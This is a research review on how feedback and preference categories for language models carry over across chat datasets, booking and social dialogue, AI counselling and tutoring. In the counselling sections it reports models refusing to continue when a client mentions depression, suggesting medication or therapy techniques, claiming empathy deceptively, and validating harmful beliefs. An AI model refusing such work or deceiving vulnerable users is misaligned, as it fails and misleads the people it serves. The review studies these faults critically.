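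Most traits had similar strength in all three datasets. People favoured answers that were more verbose, were more structured or gave more examples, and disfavoured concise ones. Politeness was an exception, as reported earlier, and so were two safety-related traits. Including ethical considerations had a strength of 0.08 in MultiPref and 0.13 in PRISM but about zero in LMArena, and avoiding harmful information showed a similar gap.

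Some of this similarity comes from the measure, though. A trait that rarely applies gets a strength near zero everywhere, even if people feel strongly about it when it does. Kappa without the weighting shows larger differences:

| The chosen answer... | MultiPref | LMArena | PRISM | Share of pairs where the trait applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more factually correct | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 14–30% |
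| is more verbose | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 94–96% |
| is more polite | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 34–58% |
| uses more casual language | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 7–17% |
| uses more humour | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.16 | 1–5% |
| refuses to answer | 0.18 | −0.75 | −0.33 | 5–16% |
| is more offensive | −0.70 | 0.74 | −0.43 | 1–2% |

Kappa changes sign between at least two datasets for 16 of the 40 traits. Several of those values are close to zero or are based on very few pairs. For instance, offensiveness applied in just 70 of the 10,000 LMArena comparisons. Still, the offensiveness row gives some reason to doubt the sorting above, which counts "toxic" among the reasons likely to transfer. A rare trait can matter more than a common one to a developer worried about safety.

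The other 24 traits kept their direction, which is reasonable evidence for partial transfer between chat datasets. That evidence is weaker for factual correctness than it looks in the table, because the AI judge matched two human annotators on which answer was more correct only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The exception for politeness is uncertain too, because the two annotators barely agreed beyond chance (kappa 0.09) on whether the answers differed in politeness. *Feedback Forensics* also didn't control for length, so some of the apparent preference for examples and structure may be a preference for longer answers.

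### Is it the task or the people?

None of these comparisons between datasets isolates the task. Movva and colleagues write a preference dataset as the product of three distributions:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two answers | prompt) × Pr(choice | prompt, two answers)

A new task brings new prompts, but moving from PRISM to Reddit also changes the answers, which are forum comments, and the choices, which are upvotes. People may like jokes from one another but not from a chatbot, so the conflict over jokes may not be due to the task. The conflict over refusals is probably weak evidence about tasks too. Both datasets include requests for harmful content, but visitors to a public voting site and annotators helping to train a harmless assistant want different things.

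Some comparisons within a single dataset are more informative. In MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of 10,000 pairs, so the prompts and answers stayed fixed while the judges changed. The judges broadly favoured the same traits, but to different degrees. The preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Expertise therefore made little difference to which traits the judges favoured, although a larger difference in what they wanted might have.

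The 2025 version of Feedback Forensics also compared writing tasks within LMArena, which comes closer to changing only the task. Conciseness had a strength of +0.10 for professional emails, −0.06 for CVs and cover letters, and −0.12 for song lyrics. Formal language counted in favour of CVs (+0.14) but against professional emails (−0.08), perhaps because the models' emails were already too stiff. A few of these reversals could be noise, since the comparison has no margins of error and each topic includes only some of the 10,000 conversations. People who ask for song lyrics may also differ from people who ask for cover letters. But the site and the collection period were the same, and the 0.22 gap in conciseness between emails and songs is larger than the gap between experts and non-experts on any trait in MultiPref. A threshold for "too wordy" learned from one kind of writing may therefore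 be wrong for another.

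## Do feedback categories carry over between task-oriented and social conversation?

Suppose a user asks a booking system for an expensive restaurant, it suggests a cheap one, and she replies, "No, I wanted somewhere expensive." A developer could classify this feedback by the system's error (it got the price range wrong) or by the user's reaction (she corrected it). If a chatbot responds to a story about her dog by asking what bread she likes, the error is quite different, but she might react in much the same way.

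So far, categories of reactions have carried over between kinds of conversation better than categories of mistakes. This is only mild evidence against the conjecture that social dialogue needs a new taxonomy, because the dislikes listed for document-based answers mostly describe mistakes.

### From flight bookings to small talk

The first taxonomies of dialogue errors were for task-oriented systems, often spoken ones. In 2007, Möller and colleagues sorted the errors of spoken systems into five levels, ranging from word recognition to the user's overall goal, as described in *CoPrUS* (Steindl, Schäfer and Ludwig, 2024). Some taxonomies suited only one kind of machine, such as one for a service robot that included errors in pointing, which a text chatbot can't make.

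Other researchers started from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which are roughly to be as informative as needed, truthful, relevant and clear. In 1996, Dybkjær and colleagues used the maxims to classify errors in a flight-booking system, apparently with success. The maxims worked less well when *Towards Taxonomy of Errors in Chat-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues, 2015) applied them to open-ended chat.

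Volunteers held 1,146 conversations in Japanese with a chatbot, and annotators judged that about 40% of its replies made it hard to continue the conversation. From these replies and the annotators' comments, the researchers made 16 categories, eight of which came from Grice's maxims. When three annotators labelled each of 580 replies, their agreement was low (kappa = 0.24). It rose to 0.36 when the researchers merged the eight Gricean categories into one. Annotators often couldn't agree whether the chatbot had failed to understand the user or had said something irrelevant. If a user asks about the chatbot's hobbies and it responds by asking about her last trip, either label seems reasonable.

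The team suggests that chatbots of the time were too uncooperative for the maxims to distinguish between their errors, or that one reply could break several maxims at once. The comparison with flight booking is loose because the systems and the exact categories also differed.

A clustering program produced a second list by sorting more than 1,500 written comments on chatbots' errors into 17 groups. Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems*, combined the two lists into a new set of 17 categories. When expert annotators labelled the same 599 faulty replies, their agreement (kappa) was 0.19 with the list from theory, 0.36 with the list from comments and 0.57 with the combined list. This is decent evidence for building categories from comments on the new task, with some theory to organise them. However, the team had developed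 the combined list using other conversations with the same three chatbots, which probably gave that list an advantage.

A category's usefulness also depends on how good the chatbot is. Ignored questions made up 18% to 24% of the errors of those three chatbots, but only 1% and 4% for two newer ones built on neural networks. Self-contradiction rose from at most 2% of errors to 27% and 12%. These figures are rough, since each newer chatbot had only ten conversations, but they suggest that a taxonomy can go out of date even if the task stays the same. Today's models are far more capable than any of these five.

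### One list for bookings and small talk

*Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback* (Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues, 2023) applied the combined list to six datasets. Three are task-oriented. MultiWoZ and SGD cover bookings and enquiries in several domains, and BABI has scripted restaurant bookings. Two are social. In PersonaChat, pairs of people get to know each other, and in the Self-Feeding Chatbot data, people chat with a bot from 2019. In the sixth, Wizards-of-Wikipedia, people have conversations based on factual knowledge.

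The researchers read 200 conversations from each dataset, found 79 errors and cut the 17 categories to ten. They dropped four they never saw, including grammatical errors and replies with a missing word, and dropped "contradiction" because other categories covered it. They merged ignored proposals with ignored requests, and ignored greetings with a general lack of sociality. They combined repetition and self-contradiction into one category, "conversationality", for a system that has lost track of the conversation. They also widened "wrong information" to include false factual knowledge.

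Most of these changes tidy up existing categories. The one wholly new category is "attribute error", for a system that gets the details of a request wrong, as in the cheap restaurant example. The list for social chat had no category for this error, yet it was the most common one in the task-oriented data, making up 7 of the 20 errors that Petrak and colleagues found there in a second, larger round of annotation.

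Merging repetition with self-contradiction shows the opposite risk. It made sense for these datasets, where both were rare, but self-contradiction was one of the main faults of the newer chatbots in the 2021 study. A developer who used the shorter list on those chatbots couldn't tell which of the two faults to fix.

The second round covered 1,155 conversations and found 188 errors. PersonaChat had only eight of them, and the rest were distributed as follows:

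| Error | Three task-oriented datasets | Self-Feeding Chatbot | Wizards-of-Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a question | 2 | 67 | 0 |
| Changes topic without explanation | 0 | 62 | 4 |
| Gets the details of a request wrong | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores a request or an expectation | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| States something false | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Other categories | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **20** | **138** | **22** |

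The columns differ greatly, but the task is only one possible cause. Nearly all of the social errors came from a single weak chatbot, whereas MultiWoZ and SGD contain conversations between people. Petrak and colleagues note that people hint politely when another person makes a mistake but tell a bot bluntly that it is wrong.

The 20 task-oriented errors are also too few to show much about what goes wrong in real bookings. Steindl and colleagues call the MultiWoZ conversations "sterile" and suggest that crowd workers, who were paid to produce good dialogues, avoided the misunderstandings that real customers have. In the earlier work on spoken systems, Möller and colleagues found communication errors in 28% to 32% of conversations, depending on the situation.

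Agreement between annotators depended much more on the data than on the list of categories. Petrak and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. Among conversations that a filter had flagged as likely to contain a complaint, alpha was 0.89 with the old list and 0.91 with the new one when people talked to bots. When people talked to each other, it was 0.02 and 0.16, both poor. Even the small improvement is uncertain, because the researchers obtained most of the scores for the old list by converting labels from the new one. Neither list had an "Other" label, so coverage can't be calculated.

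### What small talk adds

A taxonomy for small talk has to separate good changes of subject from bad ones. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), a study of learning from complaints to chatbots, gives "That's a quick topic change!" as an example of how a user might object. The 2021 taxonomy counts a change of topic as an error only if the chatbot gives no reasonable explanation and hasn't first acknowledged what the user said. The "off-topic" category for document-based answers has no such exception.

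A social chatbot also needs a consistent persona. In one of the 2021 examples, a chatbot says it has just joined a company in Nagoya, then describes itself as a housewife. The two statements conflict, but the category "factually wrong" doesn't really fit because there is no fact about the chatbot's job to check. The comment has to refer to both turns, and an annotator who reads only the second would miss the conflict.

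Even a category that applies to both kinds of conversation can cover different problems, such as unengaging replies and unfinished tasks. "Ignore expectation" applies to a chatbot that answers "Do you have favourite sweets?" with "Yes", because the user expected to hear which ones. In the booking data, the same label applies to a system that books the hotel but not the train the user also asked for.

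The category "lack of common sense" may count some replies that people like as errors. Petrak and colleagues define it as information that opposes the majority's opinion. In their example, a user says that success takes hard work, and the system replies, in effect, that what will be will be. Many people would enjoy that reply more than simple agreement.

Neither the 2021 list nor the shorter one has a category for empathy or interest. "Lack of sociality" covers insults and disrespect, and an annotator could perhaps stretch it to include a chatbot that responds coldly to bad news, but a dull reply has no obvious place. This is probably because the categories began with replies that made a conversation hard to continue, and a conversation can be boring without breaking down. The list for document-based answers does better because it counts "engaging—maybe even a little funny" as a merit, though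 not everyone shares Reddit users' taste for jokes.

Some feedback categories depend on the chatbot's design. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022) describes a chatbot that searches the internet, and users who disliked a reply could choose "using a better search query" as the remedy. That category would be useless for a social chatbot that doesn't search, even if people talked to both about the same things.

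### Finding errors that nobody listed

If nobody can anticipate every category, a program could look for new ones. In *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025) trained a system called SEEED to look for them in conversations, without comments from users.

A language model first summarises the conversation, focusing on signs that something is wrong with the last reply. Two smaller models turn the conversation and its summary into lists of numbers, which the system combines and uses to group similar cases. During training, the system learns to place examples of the same known error close together and examples of different errors further apart. If a new case falls into a group that matches no known error, a language model writes a definition for that group, and the system adds it to the list of known errors.

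To test the system, the researchers hid some error types during training and measured how often it identified them. With a quarter of the types hidden, SEEED correctly identified 34% to 68% of the hidden errors, depending on the dataset, compared with 0% to 25% for GPT-4o and about 10% for random guessing. Simpler clustering methods sometimes matched SEEED or did slightly better. SEEED got most of the hidden errors wrong on two of the three datasets, so a person would have to check what it finds.

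The hidden errors came from the same datasets as the known ones, so the test resembles updating a chatbot more than moving it from bookings to small talk. In such a move, the conversations would change along with the errors, and a program that groups similar conversations might misclassify a new subject as a new kind of error.

### Five ways to react

Petrak and colleagues (2023) also sorted what users did after an error into five patterns, shown in the first five rows of the table below. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) adapted these patterns for LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with 25 language models. They added praise and dropped "ignores the error and carries on", which can't be identified unless someone has already marked the error.

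| Reaction | Task-oriented (20 errors) | Self-Feeding Chatbot (138 errors) | LMSYS (101 pieces of feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the error and carries on | 9 | 39 | – |
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 4 | 0 | 37 |
| Objects and gives a correction | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Objects without a correction | 1 | 36 | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | 2 | 59 | 24 |
| Praises the reply | – | – | 9 |

The frequencies vary widely, but nearly every category appears in each column. Rephrasing never occurred with the social chatbot but was the most common reaction in LMSYS. This is probably because people often ask general-purpose models to do things, as they would a booking system, so they have a request to repeat, while people making small talk usually don't.

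Users probably ignore errors more often than the table suggests, because about half the conversations were chosen for containing a phrase that sounded like a complaint. In the randomly chosen conversations with the social chatbot, users ignored 35 of 46 errors, and a taxonomy of reactions can't recover criticism that users don't express.

The wording of a complaint also carries over less well than the category. Petrak and colleagues searched for complaints by comparing users' sentences with 67 examples, such as "That doesn't answer my question" and "Instead could it be in Madrid?". They checked 100 of the matching conversations from each dataset and found errors in 92 with the social chatbot but only 8 from MultiWoZ. Customers change their minds, ask for alternatives and state preferences, all of which can sound like complaints. A detector trained on small talk would probably raise many false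 alarms on booking conversations.

People apply the five LMSYS categories fairly consistently. In the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, two annotators judged whether each message contained feedback (kappa = 0.65 for agreement). When both found feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, then applied the same categories to LMSYS and to WildChat, which has longer conversations and more complex requests. They labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations. Agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a turn contained feedback and 0.60 on the exact category, about as high as on the data the categories came from. They also compared the categories with Shaikh and colleagues' taxonomy, which has seven categories for how users and models establish that they understand each other. Five of the seven matched,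 and Liu and colleagues do not consider the other two, "next turns" and "follow-ups", to be feedback.

This is the best evidence of transfer from these studies, though LMSYS and WildChat are both logs of general chat with language models. None of the studies tested the revised categories on a social chatbot or a booking system. In the 2023 study, annotators agreed well on the original reactions for the social chatbot (0.72 and 0.79), but agreement was no higher than 0.23 on any other dataset, partly because annotators first had to agree that there was an error.

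### Can a model find the reactions?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Mixtral, an open language model, to extract feedback from the conversations they had annotated by hand. With the five categories in its prompt, it returned 134 spans, 58 of which matched the human annotation. Without the categories, it returned 693 spans, and none matched.

The researchers conclude that a detailed taxonomy helps with extraction. The difference is large, but the second prompt changed more than the categories. In it, the researchers asked for any text that was informative about the user's satisfaction, along with a rating from 1 to 5. Mixtral often picked out the user's opening request, which can't be feedback because there is no reply yet. Defining feedback as a response to the model's last answer might have prevented this without any categories. Shortening the list didn't simply make the task easier either,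 because in another test, with only rephrasing and praise on the list, the model added categories such as "Asking for Assistance".

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini label every turn using the original prompt. It was right about whether a turn contained feedback only 31.5% of the time, and about the exact category 22.3% of the time. A new prompt with worked examples raised these figures to 41.6% and 49.0%, which presumably come from separate runs, since the second is higher than the first. This small model couldn't reliably apply the categories that people could agree on, though newer models may well do better.

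### What a reaction is worth in training

Researchers have rarely tested the categories themselves in training. Liu and colleagues ran a related test of whether the content of a complaint adds anything to the fact that someone complained. For requests where the first answer had drawn negative feedback, they had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the request alone or from the old answer and the user's complaint as well. Then they trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set of new answers.

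Including the complaint improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, it lowered scores in all four. Mistral's score fell from 51.7 to 31.8 when the complaints came from WildChat. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely. Their rewriter received the user's words, which contain more detail than a label like "objects and gives a correction", so the label alone would probably add even less.

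Reactions seem more useful as a measure of satisfaction. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, sorted WildChat users' replies into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and left out the neutral ones. They trained a reward model on the remaining 186,000 examples without preference pairs. It scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether superficial style distorts reward models' judgments, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model in the comparison. On RewardBench, another standard test, it scored 86.0%, below most conventional models in the comparison.

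These studies classify follow-up questions differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a request for clarification as negative feedback, because the user expected something that the answer left out. Peng and colleagues count a relevant follow-up as positive, because it shows engagement. Liu and colleagues don't count follow-ups as feedback at all. Requests for clarification and engaged follow-ups are hard to tell apart, and in small talk a question is often a sign of interest. A team that applied the clarification category from assistants to a social chatbot could therefore penalize replies that interest people and train the chatbot to be less interesting.

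Praise and complaints can mislead a reward model about safety, as the LMArena votes did. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for going along with harmful requests, and Peng and colleagues found that some users complained about refusals that were correct. Peng and colleagues fixed 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of their data. This raised the share of tests in which the smaller of their two reward models preferred a justified refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. However, it lowered accuracy on harmless requests, where the model should prefer a helpful answer, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

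## What must feedback on therapy and counselling capture?

Feedback on counselling has to record whether a reply suits the moment in the conversation, because a fluent, accurate and detailed reply can still come too soon. It also has to record what the counsellor never did, which may become clear only at the end of a session. Clinicians who review AI counsellors use some of the same categories as the list for document-based answers, but several of their most serious criticisms have no equivalent on it.

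### Advising before listening

Chaszczewicz, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors*, train annotators with a short exchange about loneliness. Someone tells a peer counsellor, a layperson who offers support, that their friends are busy and that they haven't found a partner for a long time. When the counsellor asks why, the person mentions a low income and a college town where most single women are ten years younger. The counsellor says that people sometimes meet through mutual friends and asks whether any friends could make introductions.

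A language model might instead reply with five sensible, inexpensive ways to meet people. An annotator using the list for document-based answers would struggle to find a fault, because the advice is correct and on topic, and "suggests possibilities" is one of the listed merits. But the model hasn't asked what the loneliness is like or how the person feels about their age and income. The same suggestions might be welcome half an hour later, after the person has talked about these things.

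Chaszczewicz and colleagues designed their taxonomy with senior psychotherapy supervisors, each with over 20 years of experience, in four one-hour sessions. It has five parts, which annotators fill in for each of the counsellor's replies:

1. **Appropriateness:** whether the reply follows good practice in active listening. If it does, the criticism stops here.
2. **Goal and alignment:** what the counsellor should be trying to achieve at this point, and how the reply could come closer to it.
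3. **Areas for improvement:** which of eight skills the reply handled badly.
4. **Alternative response:** a reply that would serve the goal better.
5. **Positive reinforcement (optional):** which of the same eight skills the reply handled well.

In one worked example, a counsellor tells someone grieving for a friend that they probably felt empty after the death. The researchers say the counsellor's goal should be to learn more about the person's experience. They flag "reflections", because the counsellor assumed something the person hadn't said, and also flag "questions" and "empathy". Their alternative reply acknowledges how important the friend was and asks what the two friends did together.

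The table shows how often annotators criticised and praised each skill in 400 conversations.

| Skill | Example of a mistake | Criticised | Praised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections | Assumes more than the person said | 616 | 831 |
| Questions | Asks several questions at once | 1,431 | 1,995 |
| Suggestions | Gives advice too early | 1,159 | 259 |
| Validation | Doesn't tell the person that their feelings are normal | 901 | 1,774 |
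| Self-disclosure | Talks too long about the counsellor's own life | 558 | 614 |
| Empathy | Offers sympathy instead of empathy | 1,185 | 3,313 |
| Professionalism | Overuses slang, or sounds robotic | 279 | 462 |
| Structure | Has too many topics open at once | 333 | 1,030 |

"Suggestions" is the only skill that annotators criticised more often than they praised, and by more than four to one.

The goal is the one part of this feedback that a list of faults doesn't include. When someone asks a question about a document, the question supplies the goal, and annotators only have to judge whether the answer meets it. In counselling, the person may not have asked for anything, and the goal can change from one reply to the next. Asking about introductions is reasonable if the goal is to plan next steps, but poor if the goal is to understand the person's loneliness. A team could add "premature advice"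 to a general list, but two annotators with different goals in mind would still apply it differently. Annotators also write the goal in their own words, so it can't be counted like a category.

The supervisors' view of the right goal is only one possible view. They were clinicians reading a transcript, and the lonely person may well have wanted a suggestion.

### From annotations to a feedback model

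The 400 conversations contain 8,179 replies by counsellors, and annotators judged 42% of them inappropriate. The counsellors were crowd workers with brief training, so this rate is weak evidence of how often language models make the same mistakes. GPT-4 drafted the feedback and two experts, each with over ten years of practice, revised it. In a pilot, experts preferred feedback made this way in 61% of comparisons and feedback written by experts alone in 19%.

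Chaszczewicz and colleagues didn't measure whether experts chose the same skills, so the taxonomy's kappa is unknown. They reasoned that several different critiques of a reply can be valid, and had experts rate one another's work instead. One of the three experts in the pilot received average ratings of only 2.2 and 2.6 out of 5 from the other two, and didn't take part in the final annotation.

They then trained Llama-2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, to produce the feedback, and used the taxonomy itself to improve the result. The model criticises a reply and writes an alternative. The researchers put the alternative into the conversation in place of the original reply and ask the model to assess it:

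score = Pr(the model labels the alternative "appropriate")

Feedback is probably poor if the model would criticise the alternative it proposed. For each reply, the highest- and lowest-scoring samples of feedback form a preference pair for further training. The score does not reflect how the person in distress would respond.

The researchers cared most about the worst feedback, since bad advice to a counsellor could harm someone. The extra training raised the average score of the lowest-scoring 1% of samples from 0.28 to 0.56, though some of that rise is unsurprising because the model was training on its own score. The experts' ratings, which are better evidence, rose from 2.61 to 3.16 out of 5 for the worst 1%. On 20 whole conversations, experts gave 4.10 overall to the model's feedback and 4.35 to feedback from GPT-4 and experts together. All the models in the comparison used the full taxonomy,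 so we can't tell how much the goals or the eight skills contributed.

### What a whole session shows

Supervisors can also rate an entire session. In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people identify and challenge unhelpful thoughts, they use fidelity scales to measure how closely and competently a therapist follows the treatment. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can apply one of these scales designed for clients with psychosis.

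The scale has 60 items in ten groups of six. Five groups cover general skills: setting an agenda, asking for feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness and collaboration. The other five cover guided discovery (using questions to help clients examine their own assumptions), key thoughts and beliefs, choice of intervention, homework and social skills training. For each item, the rater records whether the therapist did it, wrongly left it out or rightly left it out. The therapist earns the point by either doing it or rightly leaving it out.

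The scale therefore captures omissions that marking sentences would miss, such as not reviewing last week's homework. It also has items on whether the therapist kept to the agenda and balanced talking with listening, which are hard to judge from any one sentence. But a therapist can't tell from a low score for collaboration which reply to change. One method that Pillai and colleagues tested addresses this by having the model extract relevant passages before rating each item.

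Two supervisors rated 30 one-hour sessions with real clients. On the ten sessions they both rated, their agreement (kappa) was 0.71. The highest kappa from three small open models was 0.50. Pillai and colleagues preferred a 9-billion-parameter model that rated one group of items at a time. Its kappa was 0.46, but its average scores were almost unbiased. Larger models might do better, though a small one can run locally and keep clients' words private.

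The preferred model was much better at rating some groups than others. The correlation between its ratings and the supervisors' was 0.57 for social skills training and about 0.4 for agendas and key thoughts, but only 0.11 for collaboration and 0.08 for guided discovery. How easy something is to spot in a transcript can be only part of the explanation. Guided discovery is harder to spot than a role play because it depends on the purpose of a question, but asking for feedback seems as easy to spot as a role play, and the correlation for it was also 0.08.

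In a separate trial, one therapist gave CBT to some clients and supportive contact to others. The model's scores were higher for the CBT sessions on all five CBT-specific skills, though not significantly for guided discovery. The model can apparently detect whether a therapist delivered CBT, but its agreement with supervisors is too low for it to replace them.

### What clinicians object to in AI replies

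For *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), 100 mental health professionals evaluated answers to 100 questions from a public counselling forum. Each question had answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, plus the top-voted answer from a human therapist, and the professionals didn't know who or what wrote each one. Five professionals rated each answer, for a total of 2,000 evaluations. They scored overall quality, empathy, specificity, factual consistency and toxicity, and flagged medical advice that only a licensed professional should give. They also picked out the passages behind their ratings and explained some of them in writing.

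Llama scored highest overall, with 4.29 out of 5, and the human therapists lowest, with 2.60. Forum posts are a poor guide to what therapists do in sessions, so this isn't a fair comparison. Among low-rated answers, the most common complaint about Llama was that it overgeneralised or assumed too much (67%), while for Gemini it was a lack of empathy (44%).

Ten of the professionals then wrote 120 questions to provoke six narrower faults, and five others checked the replies of nine models. GPT-5 engaged more than GPT-3.5 and therefore overstepped more. On the questions designed to provoke each fault, GPT-5 sounded apathetic in 15% of its replies, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5, but it suggested specific therapy techniques in 85%, compared with 20%, and medication in 47%, compared with 5%.

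A specific recommendation would be a merit in most tasks, but in therapy and counselling its value depends on who gives it and what they know about the person, neither of which is apparent from the text. Without knowing that licensed therapists had written the human answers, the professionals flagged medical advice in 17% of them, more than for any of the three models.

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) covers longer conversations. Over 18 months, seven peer counsellors held 110 sessions with models prompted to deliver CBT. They talked about their own problems in the sessions and discussed the results in weekly meetings. Three licensed psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions. From the counsellors' and psychologists' comments, the researchers derived 15 ethical violations under five themes: ignoring the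 client's context, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, discrimination, and poor handling of crises. The paper gives no frequencies, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the list shows what clinicians object to but not how often current models do it.

One violation is agreeing too readily. A client said she felt her father wished she had never been born, and the model treated this as a painful fact when it should have helped her question it. A user might well prefer such a reply, so thumbs-up votes and reactions in chat logs would not reliably reveal the fault.

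Recent models still leave out questions they should ask. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) scored 125 configurations of 33 models on conversations with 200 simulated clients, most of whom were at risk of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. On a 47-item rubric, nearly all the configurations did well on supportive conversation, and the average for clinical judgement was 99.8 out of 100. The average for exploring risk, or asking the questions needed to understand the danger, was 79.9, and scores ranged from 22 to 93.

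The table matches criticisms from these three studies with the list for document-based answers. The matches are judgement calls, and "weak opinion or advice" could arguably cover some rows marked "none".

| Clinicians' criticism | Nearest reason for disliking a span | What the general reason misses |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts accepted knowledge | Factually wrong | Little |
| Isn't tailored to the person | Generic or incomplete | Little |
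| Dismisses or stigmatises | Toxic; wrong tone | Little |
| Turns the session into a lecture | Too wordy | How much the client gets to say |
| Imposes solutions | None | Whether the client could think first |
| Validates harmful beliefs | None | That the client may like the reply |
| Gives advice that requires a licence | None | Who is speaking |
| Claims to understand or care | None | That the speaker is a machine |
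| Doesn't explore risk | Lacks depth, at a stretch | Which question is missing |

Even within mental health, researchers haven't agreed on one list of criteria. *CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) combined the criteria of CounselBench and two similar benchmarks into 17 categories. Only empathy appeared in all three benchmarks, and 14 of the 17 appeared in just one. The choice of list had little effect on which models ranked best and worst overall. Rankings shifted more when the benchmarks used related but different criteria, such as "specificity" and "active listening". Sprigler and colleagues attribute these shifts to the definitions, but some of the models that changed places had almost identical scores. As with translation errors, it seems that categories can be less precise for ranking systems than for explaining what went wrong.

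### Experts don't always agree

Agreement between clinicians varies widely across studies. In CounselBench, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.72 and 0.83 for the five scored criteria. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies on eight criteria. Reliability was measured by the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the replies and not from the raters. It was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40.

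The material may partly explain the difference. The CounselBench raters compared four answers of very uneven quality to the same question, whereas the psychiatrists rated replies to prompts about dangers such as suicide, delusions and eating disorders. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they described different priorities: safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural context. One psychiatrist could therefore reward a firm instruction to call a crisis line while another marked it down, and their average score would represent neither view. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such conflicts are, but adding annotators wouldn't resolve them.

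Vowels and colleagues report that clinicians gave identical ratings in 89.4% of comparisons. This is raw agreement, probably inflated by items on which almost every model gets full marks. Clinicians agreed only 65.7% of the time on how severe a suicide risk was.

The same study found that GPT-4o, an older model, matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items. Models did much worse as judges in Li and colleagues' work. Most missed every sentence that several experts had flagged as toxic or false, and the best F1 for detecting the six narrow faults was 0.50. GPT-4o probably benefited from easy items and a detailed rubric calibrated against clinicians. The researchers also appear to have calibrated and tested it on the same 151 transcripts, so it may do worse on new ones.

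### Rating an AI counsellor like a human one

The main argument for rating AI counsellors on scales designed for human therapists is that many items describe observable behaviour. A model can set an agenda, summarise what a client said or explain the reason for an exercise, and a shared scale allows direct comparison with people. Several groups already rate AI counsellors on a general CBT scale. Pillai and colleagues report that one of these groups, Rollwage and colleagues (2026), found that enhanced models can approach or exceed clinicians' competence.

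But a scale designed for people may leave out faults that people rarely have. The clinicians in Iftikhar and colleagues' study saw models follow CBT closely and still fail the client, for instance by repeatedly labelling different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", which the researchers describe as high fidelity with low flexibility. Some of the models also refused to continue when a client mentioned depression, which a checklist of CBT techniques might miss. Jafari and colleagues add that clinical frameworks are designed for long-term care and can't be directly applied to rating a single reply.

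How well a high fidelity score predicts that a client will benefit also depends on why therapy works. Pillai and colleagues cite evidence that following the treatment closely is among the strongest predictors of a good outcome. Iftikhar and colleagues cite evidence that the relationship between client and therapist matters more than any particular technique. Both claims are based on therapy given by humans. If the relationship does matter more, a fidelity scale could still accurately describe what an AI counsellor did, but it would be a weaker guide to whether the client benefited.

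Empathy is the hardest category to transfer. Chaszczewicz and colleagues' annotators praised it more than any other skill, and CounselBench scores it as a merit. But clinicians working with Iftikhar and colleagues objected when a model said "I understand" or "I see you", because the model has no experience to draw on and a vulnerable person might come to depend on it. They also considered any self-disclosure by a model deceptive, although self-disclosure is one of the eight skills for human counsellors. A developer who trained a chatbot on the human counsellors' labels could therefore reward sentences these clinicians consider unethical.

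## What must feedback on tutoring capture?

Feedback on tutoring has to record how much of the work a reply leaves to the pupil. A list made for question answering has no category for that, and raters who use it can count doing the pupil's work, one of a tutor's most serious faults, as a merit. Even within teaching, categories written for maths mistakes fit science better than English conversation, and they would miss most of what a teacher writes on an essay.

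### When the correct answer is a fault

In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) train their annotators on an exchange in which a tutor asks a pupil what 5 times 6 is and the pupil says 50. The tutor replies that 5 times 10 is 50 and invites the pupil to try again. A second tutor might just say, "It's 30."

An annotator using the list for document-based answers would probably prefer the second reply, because it is short and correct and fits "directly answers my question". The hint leaves out the answer, so it would fit "generic or incomplete". A teacher would prefer the hint. The tutor knew the answer and asked the question so that the pupil would work it out. Once the tutor says "30", the pupil has nothing left to do, and the tutor can't tell whether the pupil could have solved it.

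This is the clearest case of a new task reversing a category's direction, because the purpose of the reply has changed as well as the people judging it.

This is still a researchers' rule rather than a measured preference. Maurya and colleagues based it on research that favours active practice over receiving information. They didn't ask pupils which reply they preferred or test what anyone learned. A pupil hurrying through homework might well vote for "30". The weight β on revealing the answer would then be positive for pupils and negative for teachers on the same task.

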